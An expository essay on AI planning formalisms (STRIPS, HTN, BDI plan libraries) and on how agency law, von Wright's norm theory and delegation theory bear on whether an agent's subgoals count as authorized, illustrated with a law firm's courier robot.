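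The plans for a STRIPS problem always form a regular language. A problem with a finite number of statements has a finite number of possible states, and a machine can keep track of which one the agent is in. But STRIPS cannot produce every regular language. Suppose the law firm wants its robot to ring the bell at the San Francisco office exactly three times. Let *a* be the action of ringing, so that the only acceptable plan is *aaa*. Höller and colleagues showed in 2016 that no STRIPS problem has this plan as its only solution. The proof is short:

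1. The first ring turns the initial state *s*₀ into *s*₁ = (*s*₀ \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). If *s*₁ contains any statements from the delete list, they are also on the add list, because the action removed all the others.
2. The second ring removes those statements and immediately adds them back. Everything else on the add list is already true. The state after the second ring, *s*₂, is therefore the same as *s*₁.
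3. By the same reasoning, the third ring changes nothing, so *s*₃ = *s*₁.
4. If *aaa* is a plan, the goal holds in *s*₃, and therefore in *s*₁. The action is applicable in *s*₀, so ringing once is also a plan.

Ringing four times is also a plan, because the action is applicable in *s*₂, which is the same state as *s*₃. An HTN designer only has to write one method that replaces the task Ringbell with *a*, *a*, *a*.

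Methods can also express a rule that STRIPS cannot, the earlier one about the three partners' signatures, which allows every order of *a*, *b* and *c* except *abc*. The designer writes one compound task with five methods, one for each permitted order.

The trip example does not require this extra power. A STRIPS designer could add statements representing the stages of a bus journey and a train journey, and have each action require one stage and replace it with the next. If the designer also gave Hitchhike a precondition that is never true, only the two plans that the methods allow would remain. As with the ticket precondition, the operators would then no longer describe what the agent can physically do.

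### Where HTN planning falls in the hierarchy

If no compound task can lead back to itself, HTN planning can produce any finite set of plans and nothing else. Recursive methods allow infinite sets. For example, suppose the robot has to pick up some folders and then drop off the same number. The designer can write two methods for the task:

```
Movefolders  →  Pickup, Movefolders, Dropoff
Movefolders  →  Pickup, Dropoff
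```

These methods produce every plan that consists of *n* pickups followed by *n* drop-offs. STRIPS can't express this set, because a fixed number of states isn't enough to count arbitrarily many folders. The methods have the same form as the rules of a context-free grammar, with compound tasks as the symbols to be replaced and actions as the letters. The 2014 paper proves that total-order HTN planning can produce all context-free languages and no others.

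Partial-order HTN planning goes further because the planner can interleave the parts of different tasks. Suppose one task produces *n* copies of *a* followed by *n* copies of *b*, another produces *m* copies of *c* followed by *m* copies of *d*, and the robot may mix the two. One possible plan is *aaacccbbbddd*. In any sufficiently long word of a context-free language, one can repeat one or two pieces that lie close together and get another word of the language. When the blocks in a plan like this one are long enough, such pieces reach at most two neighboring blocks, and no two neighboring blocks have to match in length. Repeating the pieces would therefore leave unequal numbers of *a* and *b*, or of *c* and *d*, so the set of plans cannot be context-free.

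HTN planning can produce only context-sensitive sets of plans. The paper's proof uses a machine that guesses a decomposition and compares it with a given plan, using memory proportional to the plan's length. HTN planning cannot produce some context-sensitive sets, such as the one in which the action *a* occurs a prime number of times. It therefore lies strictly between the context-free and the context-sensitive languages, even if the actions have no preconditions or effects.

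A program can always determine whether a given plan follows from a designer's methods, because the plans that follow from them form a context-sensitive language, and a program can test membership in any such language.

### The limits of the comparison

These results assume that both formalisms use the same action names. A STRIPS designer could easily require three rings by using three separate actions called Ring1, Ring2 and Ring3. The 2016 paper rules out renaming actions afterwards because renaming would make several of the classes identical.

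The comparison also assumes that an action's effects do not depend on the state. If effects can depend on the state, STRIPS can produce exactly the regular languages. These include the three rings and the five orders of signatures, but not the matching numbers of pickups and drop-offs. *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL* (Lin and Bercher, 2022) extended the comparison to problems with constraints in linear temporal logic, which can restrict the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one.

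The approach ignores the length of the descriptions. Two formalisms may express the same set of plans even though one needs a far longer description, which would matter a great deal to whoever writes it.

In *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (ICAPS 2026), Lauer, Zhang and colleagues studied HTN planning without ordering constraints. Methods then determine only how often each action occurs, and any constraint on the order has to come from the actions' preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS. Together, these can produce the set of plans with *n* copies of *a*, then *n* of *b*, then *n* of *c*, which is not context-free. One method replaces the compound task with an *a*, a *b*, a *c* and the compound task again, while another replaces it with nothing. Performing *b* permanently rules out *a*, and performing *c* permanently rules out both *a* and *b*.

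A designer who removed the order from the bus method would have to watch for plans in which the robot rides first and pays afterwards. Buying a ticket requires only money, so the robot could buy it before boarding, during the ride or after arriving in San Francisco. Getting out would still have to come after boarding because it requires In(bus), and the planner would still never hitchhike or leave out the ticket.

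### Deciding whether a plan exists

The extra power of methods makes planning computationally harder. For a STRIPS problem without variables, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, a result Lauer and colleagues credit to Bylander (1994). PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. The problem is solvable because a shortest plan never visits the same state twice. With *n* statements there are at most 2ⁿ states, so the program only has to consider plans with fewer than 2ⁿ actions. It can examine a plan one action at a time, remembering only the current state and the number of steps so far.

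This argument fails for HTN planning, where a plan may have to pass through the same state many times, as with the three rings. Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether it has a plan. They did so by turning a known undecidable question, whether two context-free grammars have a word in common, into a planning problem:

- Each grammar becomes a compound task, and its rules become methods. Every letter has two actions, one for each grammar.
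- The two tasks may interleave, but a statement called *turn* forces their actions to alternate, starting with the first grammar.
- When the first grammar's task produces a letter, its action adds a statement that names the letter. The second grammar's task can continue only with the action for the same letter, which deletes the statement again.
- At the end, it must again be the first grammar's turn, so every letter has found its partner.

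A plan therefore exists exactly when the two grammars can produce a common word. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of such grammars, so no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a plan exists.

A planner that systematically tries all decompositions will eventually find a plan if the methods allow one. If they don't, it may run forever, so someone waiting for an answer may be unable to tell whether the methods exclude every plan or the planner needs more time.

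Restricting the order of the subtasks makes the problem decidable. The table summarizes the results for problems without variables.

| Formalism | Sets of plans it can produce | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | some of the regular languages | PSPACE-complete |
| Unordered HTN planning | all those of STRIPS, and some that are not context-free | PSPACE-complete |
| Total-order HTN planning | exactly the context-free languages | possible in exponential time |
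| General HTN planning | all context-free languages and some of the other context-sensitive ones | undecidable |

The result for unordered HTN planning is new. Lauer and colleagues reduce the methods to a condition on how often each action may occur, then express that condition with counters that the agent's actions increase. They show that any such problem that has a plan has one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the description. A program can again check this step by step with limited memory, so unordered methods are no harder for a planner than STRIPS in worst-case complexity, although they let a designer exclude plans that STRIPS cannot.

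These are worst cases, and Nau says that most total-order problems are much simpler. Even so, a straightforward implementation can run forever on an easy problem. In the transport example in *HDDL*, a recursive method for getting to a place first gets to an intermediate place and then drives from there. If seek-plan always chose this method first, it would keep adding intermediate places and never reach an action. The methods for the trip to San Francisco are not recursive, so the procedure always stops after trying at most the bus and the train.

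## How belief-desire-intention agents use plan libraries

The HTN planner in the trip example completes its plan before the robot leaves Phoenix. If the bus then fails to come, the robot has to go back to the planner with a description of its new situation. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents instead start with a ready-made plan for the whole task and choose how to carry out each part only when they reach it. Designers write these plans in much the same form as HTN methods, so the two kinds of system get their subgoals from similar sources and differ mainly in when they make their choices.

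### The Procedural Reasoning System

*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes how an early and influential system of this kind, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), was used to control a mobile robot called Flakey. In the paper's scenario, the robot assists an astronaut on a space station. If it detects a warning light for one of the station's jets while fetching a wrench, it should interrupt the errand, deal with the fault and then fetch the wrench.

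Georgeff and Lansky thought conventional planners were too slow for such surroundings. They also pointed out that an agent learns much of what it needs to know only while acting. Somebody driving to the airport, for example, cannot decide at home which lane to take. People also acquire many of their plans through instruction or training rather than working them out from scratch, so a robot should have a large stock of procedures too.

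PRS keeps a database of beliefs about the world, a set of goals, a library of procedures and a stack of the procedures in progress, which represent its intentions. Each procedure has a condition for invoking it and a body. The body consists of subgoals rather than the executable actions of a STRIPS plan, and it can include loops and conditional branches. A subgoal can require the robot to achieve a condition, test whether it holds or preserve it over a period of time. The earlier rule that the robot must keep its bus ticket until arrival would be a goal of the last kind.

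In trials, the robot Flakey planned a path to another room, left its room, followed the corridors and avoided obstacles. When a person simulated a jet malfunction from the keyboard, Flakey interrupted its work and diagnosed the fault, following actual space shuttle procedures.

### The parts of a library plan

In 1996, Anand Rao reduced the main features of PRS to a small logic-based programming language, AgentSpeak(L). An AgentSpeak agent has a plan library Π, which is a set of triples ⟨*t*, *c*, *b*⟩:

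- *t* is the triggering event, which makes the agent consider the plan. It can be a new goal or a change in the agent's beliefs.
- *c* is the context condition, which must follow from the agent's beliefs for the plan to be usable at that moment.
- *b* is the body, a sequence of actions and subgoals.

A library plan is therefore closer to an HTN method than to the finished sequences of actions that planners return. Four library plans are enough for the trip:

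```
P1   +!Travel(Phx, SF)    : Runs(bus)    <-  !Gobybus(Phx, SF)
P2   +!Travel(Phx, SF)    : Runs(train)  <-  !Gobytrain(Phx, SF)
P3   +!Gobybus(Phx, SF)   : Have(money)  <-  Getin(bus, Phx);

Buyticket(bus);

Getout(bus, SF)
P4   +!Gobytrain(Phx, SF) : Have(money)  <-  Getin(train, Phx);

Buyticket(train);

Getout(train, SF)
```

The exclamation mark means "achieve", and the plus sign marks the arrival of a goal. According to P1, if the agent acquires the goal Travel(Phx, SF) and believes that buses are running, it can take on Gobybus(Phx, SF) as a subgoal. The robot can still perform Hitchhike, but no plan body contains it.

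### One cycle of the interpreter

The interpreter is the program that runs the library. It repeats the following cycle:

1. It adds new observations and requests to a queue of events and updates the agent's beliefs, *B*.
2. It takes an event *e* from the queue.
3. It collects the *relevant* plans, whose triggering event matches *e*: Rel(*e*) = {⟨*t*, *c*, *b*⟩ ∈ Π : *t* matches *e*}.
4. Among these it finds the *applicable* plans, whose context condition follows from the agent's beliefs: App(*e*) = {⟨*t*, *c*, *b*⟩ ∈ Rel(*e*) : *B* ⊨ *c*}.
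5. It selects one applicable plan and adopts it as an intention. If *e* came from outside, the body starts a new stack of steps. If *e* is a subgoal of an existing intention, the body goes on top of that intention's stack.
6. It picks an intention and carries out the step at the top of its stack. If the step is an action, the agent performs it. If the step is "achieve *x*", the interpreter adds the event +!*x* to the queue.

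A subgoal arises in step 6, when a plan's body posts "achieve *x*". In a later cycle, the interpreter must find a plan for *x* in the library, and that plan's body may post further subgoals. The interpreter doesn't search the operators for an action that would achieve *x*, or turn an action's unmet preconditions into subgoals. If the robot were in Tucson, a means-ends planner would make At(Phx) a subgoal because boarding the bus requires it, but an AgentSpeak agent would fail to board unless the author had written a step for getting to Phoenix.

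Systems differ in how the interpreter selects a plan in step 5. In PRS, designers can write additional procedures that choose among the others. Jason, a platform that runs an extended version of AgentSpeak, can try plans in the order the designer listed them.

### A bus that does not come

Suppose the robot believes At(Phx), Have(money), Runs(bus) and Runs(train), and the interpreter tries plans in the listed order. Boarding the bus includes waiting up to an hour for it.

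| Cycle | Event | Applicable plans | Step the agent carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk requests Travel(Phx, SF) | P1, P2 | P1 posts Gobybus(Phx, SF) |
| 2 | New subgoal Gobybus(Phx, SF) | P3 | Getin(bus, Phx), which fails after an hour |
| 3 | Gobybus(Phx, SF) fails, and so does P1 | P2 | P2 posts Gobytrain(Phx, SF) |
| 4 | New subgoal Gobytrain(Phx, SF) | P4 | Getin(train, Phx) |
| 5 | none | none needed | Buyticket(train) |
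| 6 | none | none needed | Getout(train, SF) |

P3 is the only plan for going by bus, so when it fails, Gobybus fails. P1 has no other way to continue, so it fails too. The robot still has the goal Travel and has not yet tried P2, so the interpreter checks P2's context condition against the robot's current beliefs. If the last train had left while the robot was waiting and the robot had noticed, P2 would no longer be applicable and Travel would fail, even though the robot could still hitchhike.

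BDI systems differ in how they handle failure. Traditionally, an agent gave up a goal when the plan it had selected failed. Many later systems try the alternative plans first. De Silva's *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes* uses the agent language CAN, which has a construct *P*₁ ▷ *P*₂ for this purpose. The agent tries *P*₁ and turns to *P*₂ if *P*₁ fails. In Jason, a failed goal creates an event, and a designer can write a plan that this event triggers, such as telephoning the law firm if Travel fails. Bordini and Hübner, who gave this mechanism a formal semantics, describe it as unique to Jason.

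Failure can also go unnoticed, because the interpreter normally treats Travel as complete once the robot has carried out every step, without checking At(SF). If the train ended its run in Oakland and the robot got off there without the action reporting an error, the interpreter would treat Travel as complete even though the robot was in the wrong city. CAN addresses this with goals of the form Goal(*φ*ₛ, *P*, *φ*_f). The agent runs the program *P* to achieve *φ*ₛ, tries again if *P* ends while *φ*ₛ is still false, and gives up if *φ*_f becomes true. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge show how programmers can implement several types of such goals in Jason by writing plans in certain patterns.

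### How closely libraries match HTN methods

The parts of a BDI agent correspond almost one to one to those of an HTN planner. De Silva summarizes the correspondence for CANPlan, an extension of CAN, roughly as follows:

| BDI agent | HTN planner |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | State |
| Action | Action |
| Goal that triggers a plan | Compound task |
| Library plan | Method |
| Context condition | Condition on the state |
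| Plan library | Set of methods |

De Silva, Padgham and Sardina write in *HTN-Like Solutions for Classical Planning Problems* that earlier work proved BDI execution and HTN planning have the same underlying semantics. They also apply the idea of user intent to plan libraries, which they take to describe the behavior that "the programmer" (here the designer, not the law firm) "deems acceptable for the agent to carry out".

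HTN methods can contain constraints that have no direct counterpart in CANPlan, such as the rule about keeping the ticket between two steps. De Silva translates HTN methods into CANPlan using goals like Goal(*φ*ₛ, *P*, *φ*_f), whose failure condition can stop the agent when a constraint no longer holds.

A more important difference is that a BDI agent usually acts without looking ahead. P3 and P4 have the context condition Have(money), which the HTN methods for the trip did not need because an HTN planner without money gets stuck at the ticket purchase only in its simulation. If the designer left this condition out, a BDI agent without money would actually board the bus and then fail to buy a ticket. It would turn to P2 and P4, but it could not board a train in Phoenix because it would already be on the bus. Travel would fail, leaving the robot on the bus without a ticket. To prevent this,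 the designer has to foresee the problem and write the condition, which amounts to doing part of the lookahead by hand.

Failure recovery can also produce behavior that no HTN decomposition allows. Suppose the robot boards the bus and buys a ticket, but the bus breaks down before leaving Phoenix and the driver sends everyone back to the street. The robot switches to P2, boards the train, buys a second ticket and rides to San Francisco. Every action comes from an authored plan, but the methods for Travel permit only two sequences, and neither includes both tickets. The equivalence with HTN planning therefore has to exclude recovery. In the semantics de Silva uses, the recovery rules do not apply while the agent is planning ahead.

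CANPlan lets a designer mark a part of a plan that the agent should carry out only if it first finds a complete decomposition. De Silva considers such lookahead necessary in some situations, such as when an irreversible action could lead to a dead end or when actions use up important resources. This lookahead searches only the authored library, whereas some BDI agents can search from first principles when their library has no plan.

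BDI agents can also acquire goals outside any task they received. Everything in an HTN planner's plan descends from the initial task, but a new belief can trigger a library plan, as in Flakey's response to the warning light. The courier robot's designer might write a plan that makes it look for a charging point whenever its battery is low. This response is still authored, even though nobody at the law firm asked for it and the library doesn't represent it as a means of reaching San Francisco.

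Events thus determine which of the designer's options the agent takes. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes OASIS, an air traffic system that was undergoing trials at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. An aircraft can often meet its arrival time in several ways, such as flying low at full speed. The designers included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories in the plan library, so the agents never considered the others. Changes in wind or traffic could affect which trajectory an agent chose, but they could not add new ones to the library.

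Designers can extend a plan library later, so an agent's options at any moment are the plans they have written so far. Rao and Georgeff see an advantage in this: users can begin with plans for the essential situations and add more specific ones while debugging, without modifying the existing plans. In one air combat simulation, replacing FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day.

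### Means-end reasoning in Bratman's account

The three attitudes in BDI agents come largely from the philosopher Michael Bratman, but his account of how people come to have subgoals is quite different from how these agents get theirs. Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and are not just combinations of beliefs and desires. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used this account to design an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*.

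An agent has limited time to think and limited knowledge of the future, so it makes sense to adopt plans early and leave them partial. For example, someone can decide to buy a book and choose later which route to take to the shop and which credit card to use. Adopting the plan makes later reasoning easier because it gives the agent a definite problem to solve and rules out conflicting options.

A partial plan must also become more complete over time. Bratman and colleagues call this requirement *means-end coherence*. An agent has to fill in its plan with subplans at least as extensive as it believes necessary to carry the plan out. For example, an agent that plans to read a certain book today must still decide whether to borrow it from the library or buy it. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* similarly describes an intention to cook pasta as creating pressure to get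 the ingredients, which may lead to a further intention to go to the grocery store. The pressure to adopt a subgoal comes from the agent's own intention, whether or not an author listed the subgoal or a principal approved it.

The 1988 design assigns this work to several components:

- A *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to complete the agent's partial plans.
- An *opportunity analyzer* proposes options in response to changes in the environment.
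- A *compatibility filter* removes options that conflict with existing plans.
- A *filter override* lets some of these conflicting options through when they seem important enough.
- A *deliberation process* weighs the remaining options and forms new intentions.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the filter with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace the tube in a faulty display and brings a new one. On arrival, it finds that somebody has turned the contrast down. The filter would normally remove the option of adjusting the contrast, because it conflicts with the intention to replace the tube. But the adjustment is so much cheaper that it triggers the override, and Rosie changes its plan. If the alternative were only slightly better, reconsidering might not be worth the time.

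The design also has a plan library, but Bratman and colleagues treat it as a subset of the agent's beliefs, containing what it knows about useful actions. They distinguish the library's "plans-as-recipes, or operators" from the plans that the agent has adopted. If the courier robot worked this way, its knowledge that hitchhiking leads to San Francisco would be enough for the means-end reasoner to propose hitchhiking alongside the bus and the train. The robot would reject hitchhiking only if it conflicted with another plan, such as delivering the papers by noon, or if the robot judged another option better when deliberating.

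### From reasoning to lookup

The people who built PRS knew this work well. Georgeff and Lansky thanked Bratman, Israel and Pollack in their paper, and Bratman and colleagues cited PRS as a system that acts on partial plans. PRS puts off choosing the means to a goal until it needs them, as Bratman recommended, but it usually chooses them by finding a procedure whose invocation condition matches the goal.

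Rao and Georgeff explain the main reason for this. Their abstract interpreter generates options, deliberates about them, updates its intentions and acts. They say it is impractical because it would have to draw every logical consequence of its beliefs, desires and intentions, and no program can be sure of completing the proofs this requires. Their practical version represents only beliefs about the current state, stores the means to each end as ready-made plans and keeps intentions on ordinary program stacks. Generating options then mostly involves matching triggers and checking context conditions. When the robot has to get to San Francisco, it looks up what the designer listed under Travel instead of working out what would take it there.

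Implementers also simplified other parts of the 1988 design. Cariani notes that much of the later BDI work abandoned the filter override, and that a standard textbook presentation explicitly leaves it out. The label "BDI" therefore does not indicate where an agent's subgoals come from. In Bratman's account, the agent finds them by reasoning about means, while in AgentSpeak an author writes them into plan bodies.

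PRS still did some of this reasoning instead of replacing it all with lookup. To reach a room, Flakey followed an authored procedure that called for planning a route and then following it. Other procedures worked out the route from a database of rooms and corridors, and still others turned each part of the route into subgoals, such as turning a corner. The designers had written a procedure for turning corners but had not listed the corners for any particular errand. Similarly, a library plan for the courier robot could search a bus timetable for connections. If it found a route through Los Angeles, changing buses there would be a subgoal that nobody had written down, although the library contained a procedure for changing buses.

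## What it would take to authorize a subgoal

The law firm might be happy for its courier robot to change buses in Los Angeles, although nobody at the firm has mentioned this subgoal. Whether anyone has authorized it depends on what counts as authorization.

A person *g* authorizes an agent *a* to pursue a subgoal *x* in circumstances *c* if *g* is the principal, or is entitled to act for the principal, and *g* does something that permits *a* to pursue *x* in *c*. Permission to pursue a subgoal does not extend to every means of achieving it, so a robot that is permitted to obtain a bus ticket is not thereby permitted to steal one.

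### Ability, advice, prediction and later approval

The operator Hitchhike(Phx, SF) describes something the robot can do, but not necessarily something it is permitted to do. A robot can also be permitted to buy a ticket but lack the money. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright separated permitting from enabling in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). Somebody who permits an act may only be declaring that they will tolerate it. The permission becomes a *right* if they also forbid others to interfere, and a *claim* if they order someone to make the act possible. A constitutional right to work, for example, is arguably empty for a citizen whom no employer can hire, unless it is a claim. The robot would have a claim to a bus ticket only if the firm had also told someone to give it the fare.

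Von Wright does not count advice, recommendations or warnings as norms. A designer who lists the bus before the train, so that the planner tries the cheaper option first, has made a recommendation. It does not permit the robot to do anything it wasn't already permitted to do.

A clerk who has noticed that the planner favors short plans might predict that the robot will hitchhike, without permitting it to. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), describe "weak delegation", where one agent relies in its own plan on something it expects another to do anyway. The first agent makes no request and the two make no agreement, so the second gains no authority. But a prediction can matter if the principal lets the behavior continue. DeMott, in *Ratification*, quotes an official comment that treats a principal's failure to object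 to similar past actions it knew about as relevant to an agent's authority. If the firm has watched the robot hitchhike for a year without objecting, there is a better case that the robot is authorized to do it.

Lawyers call approval after the fact *ratification*. The American Law Institute defines it as affirming someone's earlier act, which then has the same effect as if an agent had done it with actual authority. According to DeMott, the principal must know all the material facts and make clear which conduct the approval covers. In one case, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court held that the recovery did not clearly ratify it.

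If the robot hitchhikes and the firm later approves, this ratification may put the firm in the same legal position as if it had agreed beforehand. But the robot still had no authority when it got into the car, and a planner choosing subgoals cannot count on approval it has not yet received. Ratification is also weak evidence of what the principal would have permitted in advance because, as DeMott points out, a principal may ratify only to avoid a greater loss.

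### Express and implied authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has *actual authority* if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the action, and this belief accords with the principal's "manifestations" to the agent. Manifestations are what the principal has said or done.

Under Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's law textbook *Agency* (2025), this authority covers action "designated or implied in the principal's manifestations" and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. The textbook calls authority to do what the principal expressly directed *express authority*, and authority to do what is necessary or incidental to that *implied authority*. For instance, if a principal tells someone to drive a package across the country, that person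 may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf.

The bus ticket is a lot like the gasoline. If the clerk enters only a destination and we treat the robot like a human courier, the robot has express authority to go to San Francisco and implied authority to board a bus and pay the fare. The robot could physically ride without a ticket. But according to an official comment on section 2.02, quoted by the American Law Institute (2018) in a notice about a court case, it is natural to assume that a principal who wants something done also wants the agent to "proceed in the usual and ordinary way".

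The robot probably lacks implied authority to hitchhike, even if it has no money and no other way to deliver the papers. Hitchhiking is not the usual way to send legal papers, and the legal test depends on a reasonable understanding of the firm's objectives, which presumably include keeping clients' documents away from strangers.

Whether an agent may take a step depends heavily on how the step is connected to the errand, as two examples about arbitration clauses show. These clauses make people settle disputes outside the courts. In the textbook's example, a man hires an agent to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied the man in junior high school, adds a clause to the contract that sends any claims about the bullying to arbitration. The agent has no authority to sign this. In *Dye v. Tamko Building Products* (2018), homeowners hired roofers to buy and install shingles,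 and the wrapping carried an arbitration clause for disputes about the product. A federal appeals court held that the clause bound the homeowners, because buying a product includes accepting the terms of the purchase. None of these principals had mentioned arbitration. By the same reasoning, the robot could accept a bus company's ordinary terms about delays when it buys a ticket, but not a clause about an unrelated lawsuit against the firm.

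### Strong and weak permission

Von Wright observes that nobody can list every possible act. New kinds of act keep appearing, so every authority will have many acts it has never considered. An act is *weakly permitted* if the authority has not forbidden it. It is *strongly permitted* if the authority's norms also apply to it, which roughly means that the authority considered the act and decided to allow it. Von Wright does not regard weak permissions as norms.

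The robot has weak permission to hitchhike if the firm has no rule about hitchhiking, and strong permission to take the bus if the clerk has said it may. An authorization is a strong permission that comes from the principal or from someone entitled to act for the principal.

A strong permission does not require the authority to have thought of the particular act. Von Wright allows that it may be a logical consequence of other norms the authority has issued. In *Permission from an Input/Output Perspective* (2003), the logicians Makinson and van der Torre made this idea precise. They write an obligation as a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that if *a* is true, *x* is obligatory. Let *G* be a set of obligations, *P* a set of explicit permissions in the same notation, and out(*G*) the set of all obligations that follow from *G*. They define three kinds of permission:

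- (*a*, *x*) is a *negative permission* if (*a*, ¬*x*) ∉ out(*G*). No prohibition of *x* follows in situation *a*. This corresponds to weak permission.
- (*a*, *x*) is a *static positive permission* if (*a*, *x*) ∈ out(*G* ∪ {(*c*, *z*)}) for some (*c*, *z*) ∈ *P*. One temporarily treats an explicit permission as an obligation and sees what follows.
- (*a*, *x*) is a *dynamic positive permission* if there is a static permission (*c*, *z*), with *c* consistent, such that (*c*, ¬*z*) ∈ out(*G* ∪ {(*a*, ¬*x*)}). Forbidding *x* in situation *a* would then also forbid something that the rules already permit.

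The second definition uses only one explicit permission at a time. Permission to take the bus and permission to take the train do not imply that the robot may take both.

Suppose the firm has one obligation, (Ride, Ticket), which requires a ticket for riding the bus, and one explicit permission, (⊤, Ride), where ⊤ stands for any situation. Riding without a ticket is not even weakly permitted. Hitchhiking is weakly permitted, because nothing in *G* leads to a prohibition of it, but it isn't strongly permitted. To check whether having a ticket is strongly permitted, we add (⊤, Ride) to *G*. In versions of the logic that can chain norms, (⊤, Ride) and (Ride, Ticket) give (⊤, Ticket), so having a ticket is strongly permitted even though the firm only gave permission to ride.

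The result is different if the firm permits only the goal, so that *P* contains just (⊤, Arrive). If it is a fixed fact that the robot can arrive only by bus, by train or by hitchhiking, the static permission covers "bus or train or hitchhiking" but none of the three individually. If hitchhiking were the only way to arrive, the permission would cover it, because these definitions contain nothing like the law's test of what an agent could reasonably believe.

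Dynamic permissions restrict later rules. If the firm permits the bus on weekdays, the clerk cannot add a general ban on taking it in the rain without withdrawing part of that permission, because some weekdays are rainy. Logicians have since developed more systems of this kind, and *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* extends the account of permission to all of them.

### Closed and open delegation

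Agents also differ in how much their principals leave to them. Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 theory of delegation classifies cases partly by how fully the delegator specifies the task. In their 1999 restatement, Falcone and Castelfranchi write a task as a pair τ = (α, *g*), where α is an action and *g* is the state it produces. Delegating an action implies delegating some result of it, and delegating a result implies delegating at least one action that produces it, possibly one the delegator doesn't know about.

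In *closed delegation*, the delegator specifies the task completely and expects only execution. In *open delegation*, the delegator hands over an abstract action or just a result, and the agent works out the rest. The clerk would use closed delegation by giving the robot the three steps of the bus method, and open delegation by giving it only At(SF). The task Travel(Phx, SF), with its two methods, falls in between.

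Open delegation always includes some planning. By asking only for At(SF), the firm authorizes the courier to search for subgoals that would get it there, but not necessarily to pursue every subgoal it finds. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, the delegator *entitles* the agent to a task when both know that the delegator is committed not to oppose the agent's pursuit of it or be astonished by it. Most law firms would not be astonished if their courier took a bus, but many would be if it hitchhiked.

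Falcone and Castelfranchi also consider agents that depart from a closed delegation to help. In "critical help", the agent achieves the result the delegator wanted but changes the plan, as when the clerk tells the robot to take the bus and it takes the train because the bus is late. They expect the delegator will normally accept such initiative, often because the agent was at least implicitly entitled to take it. In organizations, however, an agent may exceed what its role permits even though its plan works.

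Some openness is unavoidable because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. Delegators also often lack the local knowledge needed for a complete specification. The clerk, for example, cannot know in advance which door of the bus will be free.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats the level of detail in a request and the autonomy it grants as separate dimensions. The clerk could give the robot only a destination, leaving the steps open, and still require it to ask before spending money. The paper also says that delegation is more than breaking a task into manageable parts, because someone must also assign authority and responsibility. A decomposition that assigns no authority is therefore only part of a delegation.

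### Four conditions for explicit authorization

An authorization is *explicit* if it names the subgoal or a type of act that includes the subgoal. If the agent has to infer permission from the principal's purposes, the authorization is *implied*.

Von Wright's components of a norm that one party gives to another include who issues it, what it permits or requires, and the conditions and occasions to which it applies. Somebody must also make the norm known to the agent it addresses. Together with the Restatement's rules, these components give four conditions that an explicit authorization must meet. Suppose the clerk enters the instruction "Take the bus to San Francisco today and pay on board."

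| Condition | How the instruction meets it | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone entitled to grant the permission | The firm lets the clerk send the robot on errands | A visitor to the office enters the instruction |
| An act that grants it | The clerk enters the instruction | The clerk would have agreed but entered nothing |
| Content specific enough to cover the subgoal | "Pay on board" covers Buyticket(bus) | The robot buys a yearly pass |
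| Circumstances within its scope | The robot leaves today | The client cancels the delivery before the robot leaves |

Entitlement is easiest to trace using von Wright's later chapter *Norms of Higher Order*, on permissions to issue norms. The firm might permit its office manager to let clerks give the robot permissions. If the manager then lets this clerk do so, and the clerk permits the robot to take the bus, the three acts form what von Wright calls a chain of subordination. Each permission after the first is valid relative to the one above it, so the chain breaks if the manager never gave the clerk permission.

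A chain also runs from the manufacturer to the programmer who wrote the bus method, but it does not include the firm. Something would have to connect the firm to that chain, such as a term in the rental contract. The firm's silence would not be enough. Von Wright finds it natural to assume that ordinary acts are permitted unless someone has forbidden them, but it seems more natural to him to assume that issuing norms is forbidden unless someone has permitted it.

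Authorizing a subgoal requires an act, so unexpressed approval is not enough. Under section 3.01 of the Restatement, actual authority comes from a manifestation by the principal, as the agent reasonably understands it. Von Wright compares giving a prescription to making a promise, since a person does either by using words. The law is more lenient about the form, since a principal's conduct can also give the agent a reasonable basis for believing that it has authority, according to Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*.

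How specific the consent must be depends on the act. DeMott notes that a principal may consent in general terms to everything an agent does on the principal's behalf. For conflicts of interest, Section 8.06 of the Restatement requires consent to a specific act, or to acts of a specified type that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. If the robot's manufacturer counted as the firm's agent and earned a commission from one bus line, the firm's general wish to have the papers in San Francisco would not count as consent to buying only that line's tickets.

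Circumstances can end an authorization that nobody has withdrawn. Under section 3.09, actual authority terminates when the agent should reasonably conclude from what has happened that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the robot learns at the bus station that the lawsuit has been settled and nobody needs the papers, it should not buy the ticket, even though the clerk's instruction is still in its memory.

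### The argument from authored methods

Here is the argument that an authored decomposition authorizes its subgoals and a search does not, in four premises:

1. Writing a method expresses permission for the subgoals in it.
2. The author foresaw those subgoals and approved of them.
3. The author was entitled to approve them for the principal.
4. Subgoals that a planner finds by search have no comparable approval.

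Therefore, authored decomposition supplies an authorization that search lacks.

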